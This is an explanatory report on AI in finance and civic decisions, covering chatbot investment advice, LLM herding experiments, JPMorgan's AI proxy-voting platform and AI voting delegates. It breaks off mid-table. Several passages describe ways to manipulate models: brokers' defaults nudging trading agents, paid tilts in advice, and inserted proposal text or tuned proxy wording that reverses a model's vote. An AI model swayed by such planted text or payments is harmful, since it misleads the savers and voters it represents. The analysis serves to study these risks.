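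Each step towards safety lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year. Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculate that over 20 years, a client who followed Gemini would end up with 49,000 less for every 100,000 invested, and one who followed ChatGPT with 7,900 less. Their abstract gives a much smaller loss, 1–7% of final wealth. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 49,000 is 7% of 700,000, and 100,000 would need to return over 10% a year to grow to that amount in 20 years.

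Advisers who held more shares themselves also tended to have clients who held more, so advisers aren't a neutral standard either. Gemini reproduced this pattern when the researchers gave it the adviser's personal details and portfolio, but not when they left that information out. ChatGPT showed almost no sign of it. An adviser who uses a chatbot to prepare recommendations could therefore unintentionally pass on their own taste for risk.

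The advisers' real clients were also much richer than most savers, and more than a third owned over $30 million. Only about 10% of British adults and 27% of Americans use a financial adviser. For a saver with £10,000, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually no adviser, so Choukhmane's comparison matters more than this one.

### Connecting the chatbot to an account

A chatbot connected to a brokerage account can read the saver's holdings instead of relying on a short description. In 2025 the Indian broker Zerodha let customers connect chatbots such as Claude to their accounts to analyse their investments. That year the American broker Alpaca released software that also lets a chatbot place orders, so the chatbot can become an AI delegate instead of remaining an AI adviser.

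Such a delegate could stop a portfolio from drifting by selling some shares whenever they exceeded the saver's chosen proportion. But it can make new mistakes if it sees only part of the saver's finances. Suppose a saver wants 60% of their wealth in shares and has £20,000 in shares at a broker and £30,000 in cash at a bank. Shares make up only 40%, so they should buy more. A delegate that sees only the brokerage account finds 100% in shares and sells £8,000 worth to reach 60%. The saver now has 24% of their wealth in shares and may owe tax on the sale.

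An AI agent that trades for a saver also has to interpret the broker's website. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested how defaults, suggestions and highlighted information affect the choices that AI agents make for users. They describe a sensitivity that brokers could use to influence an agent without changing its model. If the order form has an expensive service ticked by default, the agent may leave it ticked, as a hurried customer would.

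A saver who lets a model trade every week also gives it far more chances to make mistakes than one who asks once and buys a broad fund. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents in a simulated market tended to sell investments that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, a common mistake among human investors. They also expected recent price movements to continue, and acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. The researchers could change these habits by changing the agents' instructions.

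### Who pays for the recommendation

Human advisers sometimes recommend a fund because it pays them a commission. *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (2024) warns that cheap tailored advice from software can have the same conflicts of interest, hidden in algorithms that neither households nor regulators can inspect.

An advertisement beside an answer is easy to recognise, but a payment that affects the answer itself would be much harder to see. A fund company could pay for its fund to appear first in a list of three reasonable choices. A broker might pay the chatbot's owner for each new account. The owner would then profit when the chatbot told people to start investing, even if they ought to pay off a credit card first. Brokers that earn money from each trade would gain if an agent rebalanced a saver's portfolio every week instead of every year.

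Even a small tilt in advice towards funds with higher fees can be expensive. If £10,000 earns 5% a year after fees, it grows to about £43,200 in 30 years. If a fund charges one percentage point more, the return falls to 4% and the saver ends up with about £32,400, a quarter less. The difference in the first year is £100, which is easy to miss when the value of the investment can move by more than that in a week. An extra fee of 0.2 points would still cost about £2,400 over the 30 years.

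The tilt could also be profitable even if it were rare. Suppose a million people with £10,000 each ask a chatbot where to invest, and it steers one in twenty of them to the more expensive fund. The fund attracts £500 million and collects an extra £5 million in fees in the first year. The other 950,000 get good advice, so a tester who tried a few dozen prompts might find nothing wrong.

GPT-5.2's answers contain little sign that companies paid to influence them. It advised the 22-year-old to keep fees low. In the earlier draft of the study, funds from Vanguard, a company known for low charges, appeared in 6% of answers, more than any other provider's. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin appeared in 2%. But these counts don't show why a name appears. A model may recommend a large fund company because its training data mention that company often, and the answer would look the same if the company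 had paid.

Index funds allow a better test, because two funds can hold the same shares but charge different fees. A tester could describe two such funds to the chatbot, one of them from a company that pays the chatbot's owner, and ask which to buy. The cheaper fund is the right answer unless the other has some other advantage. The tester could then swap the companies' names and ask again. If the chatbot switched to the more expensive fund whenever it carried the paying company's name, that would show favouritism, but not whether the payment had caused it. Running the test before and after the fund company and the chatbot's owner signed their deal would help to settle that.

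### Do chatbots follow the crowd?

Advice that is good for one saver can destabilise a market if millions act on it together. They may do so because of herding, in which investors ignore what they know and copy other people's trades. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested AI models for herding by repeating an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals.

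In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader can see the earlier trades and gets a private signal, white for a high value and blue for a low one, that is right 70% of the time. In the first version, everybody knows that there has been news about the asset. The price then adjusts fully to each trade, and traders do best by following their own signals.

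In the second version, there is news only 15% of the time, and otherwise the asset stays at 50. Traders with a signal know there has been news, but the market maker, who sets the price, doesn't. The price therefore rises too slowly when people buy, and copying them can be profitable. In one round, traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its own signal, so if the signal was blue, it valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

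It should have bought. The four purchases and one sale suggest three more white signals than blue ones. The trader's own blue signal cancels one, which leaves two. Two white signals make the probability of a high value 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, so the asset is worth about 84. (The exact figure is 83, because a few traders act at random.)

Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The table leaves out decisions that fit none of its columns, such as trading on one signal but not the other.

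| Traders | Followed own signal | Followed the crowd | Went against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, news certain | 45.7% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| AI, news certain | 61.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| People, news uncertain | 50.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| AI, news uncertain | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AI with guidance on profit, news uncertain | 18.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |

The models never followed the crowd under the original instructions, while the professionals sometimes did. Hansen and Lee therefore suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the last row weakens that conclusion, because the models followed the crowd in almost half of their decisions when given extra guidance on how to maximise profit. Their average expected profit also rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency, so their apparent independence had come largely from ignoring useful information. Financial firms would have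 a commercial reason to correct this mistake, and Hansen and Lee expect them to adapt models in a similar way.

The models' reasoning also depended on the colours used for the signals. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad news, the models followed their own signals 98.5% of the time. Swapping the colours cut this to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what the signals implied.

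Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how AI traders behave. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI agents kept prices near the asset's true value and produced few of the booms and crashes that people create. The agents knew the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate the true value, which real investors can't do. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), which is closer to how savers use chatbots, models read long reports by financial analysts and agreed with the analysts' ratings much more often when the text included them. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with AI agents can behave in so many ways that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form.

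### When savers share a signal

A chatbot that never copies other traders can still lead its users to buy and sell together. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, every trader had a private signal. Liu, in *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the study for a central-bank conference, objects that almost all the information available to AI is public. Savers who ask the same chatbot share its mistakes, just as voters do. This can move prices in the same way as herding, although it isn't herding in Hansen and Lee's sense because nobody has copied anybody.

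Using different models may not prevent herding if the models read the same pages or share the same preferences. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* links herding among AI agents to overlap in the information they retrieve. Hansen and Lee report that *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that models prefer the shares of large companies.

Central banks and international bodies worry mainly about this kind of shared dependence. Hansen and Lee cite the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, on the risk that many firms will use similar models, and the Bank of England on the risk that a few suppliers will dominate. In 2023 Bank of England staff warned that neither firms nor supervisors would easily predict the effects of opaque trading models, according to Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial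 stability* (2023). The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make future crises more intense because it reacts quickly to shocks. A Federal Reserve speech in November 2025 said that AI in trading could make the financial system either more or less stable.

Hansen and Lee say their experiments don't address reliance on similar models, so their results don't contradict these warnings. A market could have less herding and more correlated error at the same time.

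The danger depends on what the shared advice is. Suppose 100,000 savers each invest £1,000 in a world index fund. The £100 million spreads over thousands of companies in proportion to their size and hardly moves any price. If a chatbot recommends one small company instead, the same £100 million could sharply raise its share price. Most of GPT-5.2's advice resembled the index fund example. Its failure to rebalance could matter more, because savers who rebalance help to support prices by buying shares after a crash.

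On a large Chinese AI platform, chatbot answers and share prices move together, but the data don't show which affects the other. CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares. When the AI gave a positive answer about a share and users found it useful, its price tended to rise the same day, especially if users passed the answer on or gave it a thumbs-up. Wu Fan, one of the researchers, thinks the AI mostly reflects existing market opinion, though people who trust its answers may push the price up by acting on them. Users also asked more questions when companies were in the news, and the news could have affected both the answers and the prices.

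ChatGPT outages provide a cleaner test, because a technical failure at OpenAI has nothing to do with any one company's prospects. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that people traded fewer shares during outages. This is fairly good evidence that chatbots affect how much people trade, but it doesn't show that chatbot users all buy or sell the same shares, which a bubble or crash would require.

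None of these studies traces a crash, a bubble or any other market event to shared AI advice. Hansen and Lee wrote in 2026 that market-wide effects had not yet appeared because adoption was still early. Such effects would also be hard to prove, because investigators would have to match AI companies' records of what the chatbots recommended with brokers' records of who traded.

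## JPMorgan's use of AI to vote its clients' shares

Savers who follow a chatbot's advice to buy a broad fund also give up their votes, because the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them at company meetings. In 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management began using an in-house AI platform called Proxy IQ to help decide how to vote shares in American companies.

### How a saver's money becomes a vote

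Suppose a saver puts $10,000 into a fund that invests 1% of its money in one company. The saver's part of that holding is worth $100, or two shares at $50 each, and a share usually carries one vote. If a million savers do the same, the fund's manager has two million votes. The company sends shareholders a proxy statement before its annual meeting, which lists what they will vote on, including any proposals from other shareholders. The manager studies the statement, or pays a proxy adviser to study it, and then votes.

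Brian Daly, who directs the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, how managers came to rely on proxy advisers. He began with a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting a pension plan's shares as part of the manager's fiduciary duty. The SEC adopted a similar position for investment advisers in 2003. It didn't require them to vote on everything, but most decided that voting on everything was safest. In 2004 SEC staff indicated, in letters they have since withdrawn, that a manager with a conflict of interest could avoid it by leaving the vote to a proxy adviser. Many managers then made the adviser's recommendation their default on ordinary votes too.

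Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis together have about 90% of the market, according to estimates cited by Gonzalez-Sussman, Berenblat and Cohen, in *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?*

### How far ISS moves votes

*Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues at Teneo, compares votes at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026 with those of a year earlier. Teneo is a consultancy that advises companies on shareholder votes, so it gains when companies worry about ISS. The table shows how much more support an item received on average when ISS backed it than when ISS opposed it.

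| Type of vote | 2025 (points) | 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 26 | 28 |
| Directors without a rival candidate | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| Social proposals from shareholders | 18 | 24 |
| Environmental proposals from shareholders | ISS backed none | 30 |
| Governance proposals from shareholders | 35 | 23 |

The environmental figure for 2026 depends on only two of 34 proposals, the two that ISS backed. All the gaps probably overstate ISS's influence, because ISS tends to oppose pay plans that investors would dislike anyway.

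Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen dealt with this problem in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016) by comparing nearly identical companies on either side of a cutoff used by ISS. ISS looked harder at pay plans when a company's returns to shareholders fell below the cutoff, so companies just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation cut support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points in 2010 and 2011. This is strong evidence that ISS influenced votes then, though many asset managers have since expanded their own voting teams.

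A recommendation can move votes without changing the result. If a pay plan that would have won 92% gets 67% instead, it still passes, and American votes on executive pay don't bind the board anyway. The recommendation matters more in a close contest for board seats, or when directors fear that a weak result will lead to such a contest.

### What JPMorgan changed

JPMorgan had already removed proxy advisers' recommendations from its voting systems before January 2026. The new step also ended its use of the advisers to manage its votes, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. Under the plan in an internal memo, Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*.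 Erdoes (2026), who runs the bank's Asset & Wealth Management division, writes in *Letter to Shareholders* that the switch was complete for American votes on 1 April.

News reports of the change give very different figures for the assets under management. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that J.P. Morgan Asset Management manages more than $7 trillion, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* gives over $4.5 trillion for the division that Erdoes runs. The bank's figures for the end of 2025, in J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026), explain most of the difference.

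| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $7.3 trillion | All client assets in the Asset & Wealth Management division, including money it holds but doesn't manage |
| $4.9 trillion | Assets that the division manages |
| $4.3 trillion | Assets that J.P. Morgan Asset Management manages |
| $1.3 trillion | The part of that $4.3 trillion in share portfolios |

Bonds and cash carry no votes at annual meetings, so the last row is the best guide to JPMorgan's voting power. That row includes foreign companies, which the switch doesn't cover, but leaves out any shares in mixed portfolios. Either way, the shares that Proxy IQ helps vote are worth far less than $7 trillion.

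### Who decides

Proxy IQ is formally an AI adviser, because JPMorgan's staff make the decisions. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), committees of senior staff approve the voting rules each year. Some rules fix the vote in advance unless staff record a reason for an exception. Others let staff decide case by case, as with many votes on executive pay, mergers, contested board elections, and social and environmental proposals. A proxy administrator either decides these cases from past experience or refers them to portfolio managers. Two portfolio teams may vote their clients' shares in opposite directions.

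JPMorgan still uses independent voting services, which need not be ISS or Glass Lewis, to process its voting instructions. These services can also decide how to vote when JPMorgan has a conflict of interest, or when only certain index-tracking portfolios own the shares. Its staff may still read outside research on foreign companies.

How much the staff add to an AI recommendation depends partly on how much time they have. In 2025 JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide. It ended the year with 31 stewardship specialists, who handle voting and talks with companies, or more than 3,200 proposals for each specialist. Over 1,000 investment staff share the work and many votes are routine, but nobody could study every proposal from scratch. Daly remarked that overriding a default always takes effort. If staff nearly always accept what Proxy IQ recommends, it will have almost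 as much influence as an AI delegate would.

### Politics and the regulator

Wells Fargo also left ISS. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues report that it now uses an internal voting platform that runs on technology from Broadridge, which processes shareholder votes. Carter and colleagues describe the platform as AI-enabled, like Proxy IQ, but there is less public information about what it does.

The changes came soon after an executive order of 11 December 2025, in which President Trump accused the proxy advisers of pushing political agendas. He told regulators to examine whether fund managers who follow their advice on social and environmental issues breach their fiduciary duty. The Daily Upside notes that shareholder advocacy groups dispute that the two firms work to advance liberal causes. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already criticised the advisers in his letters to shareholders,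 so the order can't be the bank's only reason for leaving them.

Daly spoke the day after the news about Proxy IQ broke. He imagined an AI agent that could compare hundreds of proxy statements with a manager's stated values and produce recommendations almost for free. But he said that people must review its output, and that managers should consider whether its use is transparent and auditable. He was speaking for himself, and his remarks are not an SEC rule. Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports that in July he again urged managers to discuss their voting with SEC staff.

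In the same speech, Daly asked whether clients should worry when a manager's votes on non-routine matters nearly always match a proxy adviser's standard policy. Clients could ask the same about a manager whose votes nearly always match its AI's recommendations.

Daly also suggested that some managers, especially those who run index funds, might reasonably not vote at all. That would give the remaining shareholders a larger share of the votes cast. If index funds hold 30% of a company and its founder holds 25%, the founder casts 25% of the votes when everyone votes and 36% when the index funds don't. Cheap AI recommendations weaken the argument that voting costs too much, but they don't settle whether managers of funds that only track an index should take positions on how companies are run.

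### The first season

JPMorgan does not appear to have published any results for Proxy IQ's first season. American funds have to disclose their votes each year, so outsiders can compare JPMorgan's votes in 2026 with its earlier ones. But those filings don't show what the AI recommended or how often staff overruled it.

The season was fairly ordinary overall. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that results largely continued earlier patterns, with strong support for directors and executive pay. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) describes fewer proposals and activist campaigns, and more fragmented voting influence. Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose from 24.3% to 27.9%. Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned.

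Their figures could hardly have shown the effect of JPMorgan's departure. If JPMorgan held 2% of every company and switched from always voting as ISS recommended to ignoring ISS, the gap on executive pay would shrink by about two points. The gap instead grew by two points, but ISS also opposed fewer pay plans than in 2025 and may have dropped its objections to the borderline ones. The gap on governance proposals shrank by 12 points because ISS backed a larger share of them, including some that most investors disliked.

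### An imitation of Proxy IQ

Andy Hall built his own version to see how such a system might behave. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he describes how he wrote instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 based on ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executive pay to performance. He then gave it 35 real shareholder proposals from recent years. With the right instructions, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. (Hall again discloses consulting income from a16z crypto and Meta.)

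Matching on 32 of 35 proposals would be consistent with a true agreement rate from about 78% to 97%. Hall also seems to have picked the instructions that produced the best match, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new proposals.

The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often ISS supported the proposals. ISS backed 13% of social proposals in 2026, so a program that opposed every one would have matched ISS 87% of the time. In 2023 and 2024 ISS backed 46%, and the same program would have matched it 54% of the time. Hall's result is much more impressive if his sample included many proposals that ISS supported.

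The model's sensitivity to its instructions is more relevant to JPMorgan, which left ISS to vote independently. When Hall changed a few words in the instructions, for example to stress "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", the model's rate of agreement with ISS shifted noticeably. Somebody at the bank has to choose between such phrases. Hall concludes that a manager can't escape ideology by using AI, because at least some of that ideology ends up in the instructions.

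He also found that adding text to a proposal could reverse the model's recommendation. He advises managers to treat AI as one adviser among several, and to write instructions that tell the model to focus on what a proposal would require the company to do and give less weight to claims about who supports it.

Companies also have an interest in how the AI reads their documents. Gonzalez-Sussman and colleagues advise boards to explain unusual decisions clearly in their proxy statements, partly because AI tools may read them. Clear explanations help human readers too, but a company could test its wording on popular models until their output favoured its pay plan, much as a political party might rewrite a web page for chatbots.

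### From two advisers to many managers

Torrenzano argues in Fortune (2026) that JPMorgan may be turning itself into a new gatekeeper. The comparison with ISS is only partly right. ISS owns none of the shares, yet its policy affects the votes of every manager that follows it, whereas JPMorgan's instructions affect only the shares it votes for its own clients.

Suppose ten managers each hold 5% of a company. If all ten follow one proxy adviser, the adviser in effect controls half the votes. When each manager writes its own instructions instead, none controls more than 5%, and if one makes a mistake, the others won't necessarily make it too. Some of the largest managers have divided their votes further. BlackRock has split its voting staff into two groups, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, and Vanguard did the same from 2026.

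If the ten managers all used the same language model, their errors would be correlated and their votes would be less independent than they look. They could also all buy the same finished product. Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes and campaigners study what wording each one favours. Control of the votes would then be nearly as concentrated as the market is now.

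Within a single asset manager, AI can give a few people more control over votes and make it harder for clients to see how they use that control. JPMorgan publishes its voting guidelines, but they leave many of the most disputed votes to judgement, and a private instruction to the AI would matter most in those votes. In 2025 JPMorgan opposed management on about 10.5% of proposals. If a new phrase in Proxy IQ's instructions made it slightly more likely to support management, and that rate fell by one percentage point, about 1,000 votes a year would change, though each could still look reasonable by itself.

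A bank has commercial reasons to go easy on company managers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's list of possible conflicts of interest includes votes on companies that are its clients and votes on deals on which the bank's own investment bankers are advising. It can respond by excluding the staff concerned, applying a fixed rule or giving the vote to an outside service. These measures work when somebody notices a conflict in a particular vote, but they wouldn't correct a general bias towards management in the AI's instructions. JPMorgan could check for such a bias by running each new version of the instructions on the previous year's proposals. If it published how many recommendations changed, and in whose favour, clients could judge the result themselves.

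Unlike a proxy adviser, JPMorgan has a fiduciary duty to the clients whose shares it votes. That gives savers some protection, but only if they or a regulator can find out that the instructions worked against them. ISS published its policies, so savers who disliked one could at least read it and object.

### Letting savers choose a policy

Some funds now let savers decide how the fund votes their part of its shares, a practice known as pass-through voting. The largest programme for individual savers is Vanguard Investor Choice, which began in 2023. Savers pick one of five voting policies instead of voting on each proposal, and the fund applies that policy to their part of its shares.

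Vanguard (2026) reports that the number of participants rose from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in 2026. Their holdings grew from $9 billion to $151 billion, still under 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. The average holding rose from about $110,000 to $298,000, which suggests that large accounts or retirement plans drove much of the growth. Nearly 80 employers and other plan sponsors take part on behalf of more than a million people, who may have no more say than before because the sponsor picks the policy.

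The table shows how participants divided their assets between the policies. The percentages don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Policy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 24% | 38% |
| Use the fund's own policy | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones policy focused on wealth | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis policy focused on environmental, social and governance issues | 18% | 12% |
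| Copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote | 1% | 1% |

Most of these savers' assets went to policies other than the fund's own, so a single policy clearly doesn't suit everyone. Age made a difference as well. Among those who hold their funds directly with Vanguard, 38% of people under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. (People who bother to choose may have stronger opinions than those who don't.)

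But choosing a policy mostly means choosing another intermediary. About a third of the assets went to policies from two proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and its smaller rival Egan-Jones. The most popular policy gives the decision to the company's own board, which shareholder votes are supposed to keep in check.

### An AI representative for each saver

No policy on Vanguard's list fits a saver who favours climate proposals except in the industry where she works. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving every saver an AI representative that learns such preferences and applies them to each proposal. They have not yet tested the idea on real shareholders.

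Savers would first answer questions about their background and views, partly in their own words. A language model would then estimate the probability that each saver would support a given proposal. The fund could give one shared model a description of each saver, or train the model further on individual savers' choices. The second method may be more accurate, but a model trained only on climate votes might predict badly on executive pay. The fund would add up the estimates, weighted by how much money each person has in it:

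Support = Σ vᵢ · pᵢ

Here v is a saver's share of the fund's money and p is the estimated probability that the saver would vote yes. Suppose a fund has three savers.

| Saver | Share of the fund | Probability of a yes | Contribution | Contribution if rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.55 | 33% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 0.90 | 9% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | 48% | 70% |

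If the fund votes all its shares with the majority, it votes no on the unrounded total and yes on the rounded one. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. They also leave open whether the fund should vote with the majority or split its shares in proportion. Whoever sets these rules can change the outcome even if savers' preferences stay the same, and the fund manager is the most likely to set them. The manager would probably also choose the model and write the questions. Savers would have more influence than they do now, but the manager would keep much of its power.

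The representative would notify savers of each vote, give its reasons and accept corrections, so that savers stay in control. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that a model may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others', and that savers may stop paying attention once software votes for them. Inattention is a smaller risk here than in public elections, because most small investors don't vote their shares now. Hall's trial casts doubt on Fulay and colleagues' claim that AI representatives would be "incorruptible".

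They hope that such a representative could eventually predict how savers would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. Predictions of how savers would vote today are easy to check by asking a sample of them. But nobody can consult a better-informed version of each saver, so a manager could defend almost any vote as what its clients would have wanted if they had understood the issue.

An older proposal might provide a partial test. Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Hélène Landemore, who is also one of Fulay's co-authors, want funds to bring together about 150 randomly chosen investors to hear experts, debate and write voting guidelines. Researchers could record each member's views beforehand, have the AI predict how that person would vote after the debate, and compare the prediction with the real vote. A model that only repeated people's first opinions would get votes wrong whenever the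 debate changed their minds. Accurate predictions would be fairly good evidence for the people who took part, but people who accept such an invitation may differ from the millions who would never attend.

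## AI delegates that learn a person's views and vote

AI representatives for shareholders apply an older and broader idea. In 2018 César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective behaviour, proposed "augmented democracy", in which every citizen has a software agent that learns their political views and helps them take part in far more decisions than they could manage alone. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a version in which each citizen's agent reads every bill and votes on it. The citizen decides how much freedom the agent has and can step in at any time.

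### From an interview to a vote

A citizen's AI delegate, like a saver's, starts by learning that person's views from an interview, choices between policies or a record of past votes. Researchers call the resulting model a digital twin of the voter.

The harder step is to predict the owner's position on a new question. Suppose a woman has told her delegate that she wants lower rents and distrusts property developers. The council then proposes to let developers build taller blocks if a fifth of the flats are cheap. She hasn't said which view she holds more strongly, so the delegate has to guess, or rely on what people like her usually think. It then casts her vote or argues her case with other delegates. It may ask for her approval every time, only in doubtful cases or never.

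The delegate's developer also has to decide whether it should follow the voter's wishes or the voter's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a language model written biographies of voters and had it vote on policy proposals for them. It instructed the model to act both as a delegate, who votes as the voter would, and as a trustee, who considers the voter's long-term interests. The model's vote on a proposal for the same voter could change depending on the instruction.

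### Predicting Brazilians' choices

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested the prediction step with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a list of 67 in the candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on their personal details, such as age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from those volunteers' personal details alone.

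The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4%. BERT, an older and much smaller model, was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The bundle rule, as Gudiño-Rosero calls it, is a tougher comparison. It assumes that left-wing voters always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65–77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule gives no answer.

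These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had no data on what each person had said about policy. A delegate that has interviewed its owner should do better. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. People aren't fully consistent, so even a perfect delegate would sometimes seem wrong.

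All six models tested on the Brazilian data predicted the choices of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives, and those of graduates more accurately than those of non-graduates. Some were also inconsistent, and could give the same answer less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places.

### How accurate delegates can reverse a result

AI delegates can change the result of a vote if they misread one side more often than the other. Suppose 52% of voters favour a measure, and their delegates vote the wrong way for 10% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents. The measure then gets only 48.7% of the vote and fails under majority rule.

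| | Share of voters | Recorded as yes | Recorded as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 52% | 46.8% | 5.2% |
| Opponents | 48% | 1.9% | 46.1% |
| Total | 100% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

The measure fails even though the delegates vote correctly for 93% of people. If they misread both sides at the same rate, about 7%, recorded support would be 51.7% and the measure would pass. Equal error rates below 50% shrink a majority but can't reverse it. Average accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between the two sides, which matters most in a close vote.

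The problem grows as accuracy falls. If delegates correctly predict the votes of 80% of opponents but only 70% of supporters, 60% of voters must actually support a measure for it to get half the recorded votes. These figures are invented, but with the models tested in Brazil, a proposal that conservatives favoured and liberals opposed would face this kind of disadvantage.

Election officials could estimate how much the delegates had understated support by asking 1,000 randomly chosen people to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with their delegates' votes. In the example, correcting the delegates' total by this amount would make it accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about three points for a poll of 1,000 people alone. Gudiño-Rosero found a similar benefit from combining people's answers with predictions. A 5% sample of the volunteers explained about 30%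 of the variation in the proposals' popularity, and adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. But a corrected total is still an estimate, and people whose delegates misread their views would still have unwanted votes on record.

### Habermolt: delegates that deliberate

A delegate can also take part in the discussion before a decision. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough of the user's views. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, and it then interviews them about the topic before taking part. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion for the user, may propose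 a statement for the whole group to adopt, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs across all the rankings.

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Some users had brought their own agents, built with software called OpenClaw. Anyone who joins such a site probably has an unusual interest in AI, so its users are a poor guide to how the public would behave.

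Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users were more alike than those they wrote after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view was replacing the user's. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

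The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges rated how ready each statement was to become policy, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the winners averages of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't easily be both specific and representative, but their judges disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were. One judge thought the specific statement represented users better than a standard summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87%.

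The most serious weakness was that users rarely corrected their agents. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Each week an AI judge compares an agent's actions with its memory and picks one that could have misrepresented the user, and the platform emails the user about it. Because the judge relies on the memory, it can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. Correcting the memory changes the agent's future opinions, but its old ones remain in every discussion it has joined.

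### Would people accept an AI representative?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to consider how to divide a budget between four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data.

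Each participant tried three ways of deciding, in random order. In one, they discussed the budget by text with four AI agents that played invented citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, an AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself, using that interview and mock interviews with four invented citizens.

| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
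|---|---|
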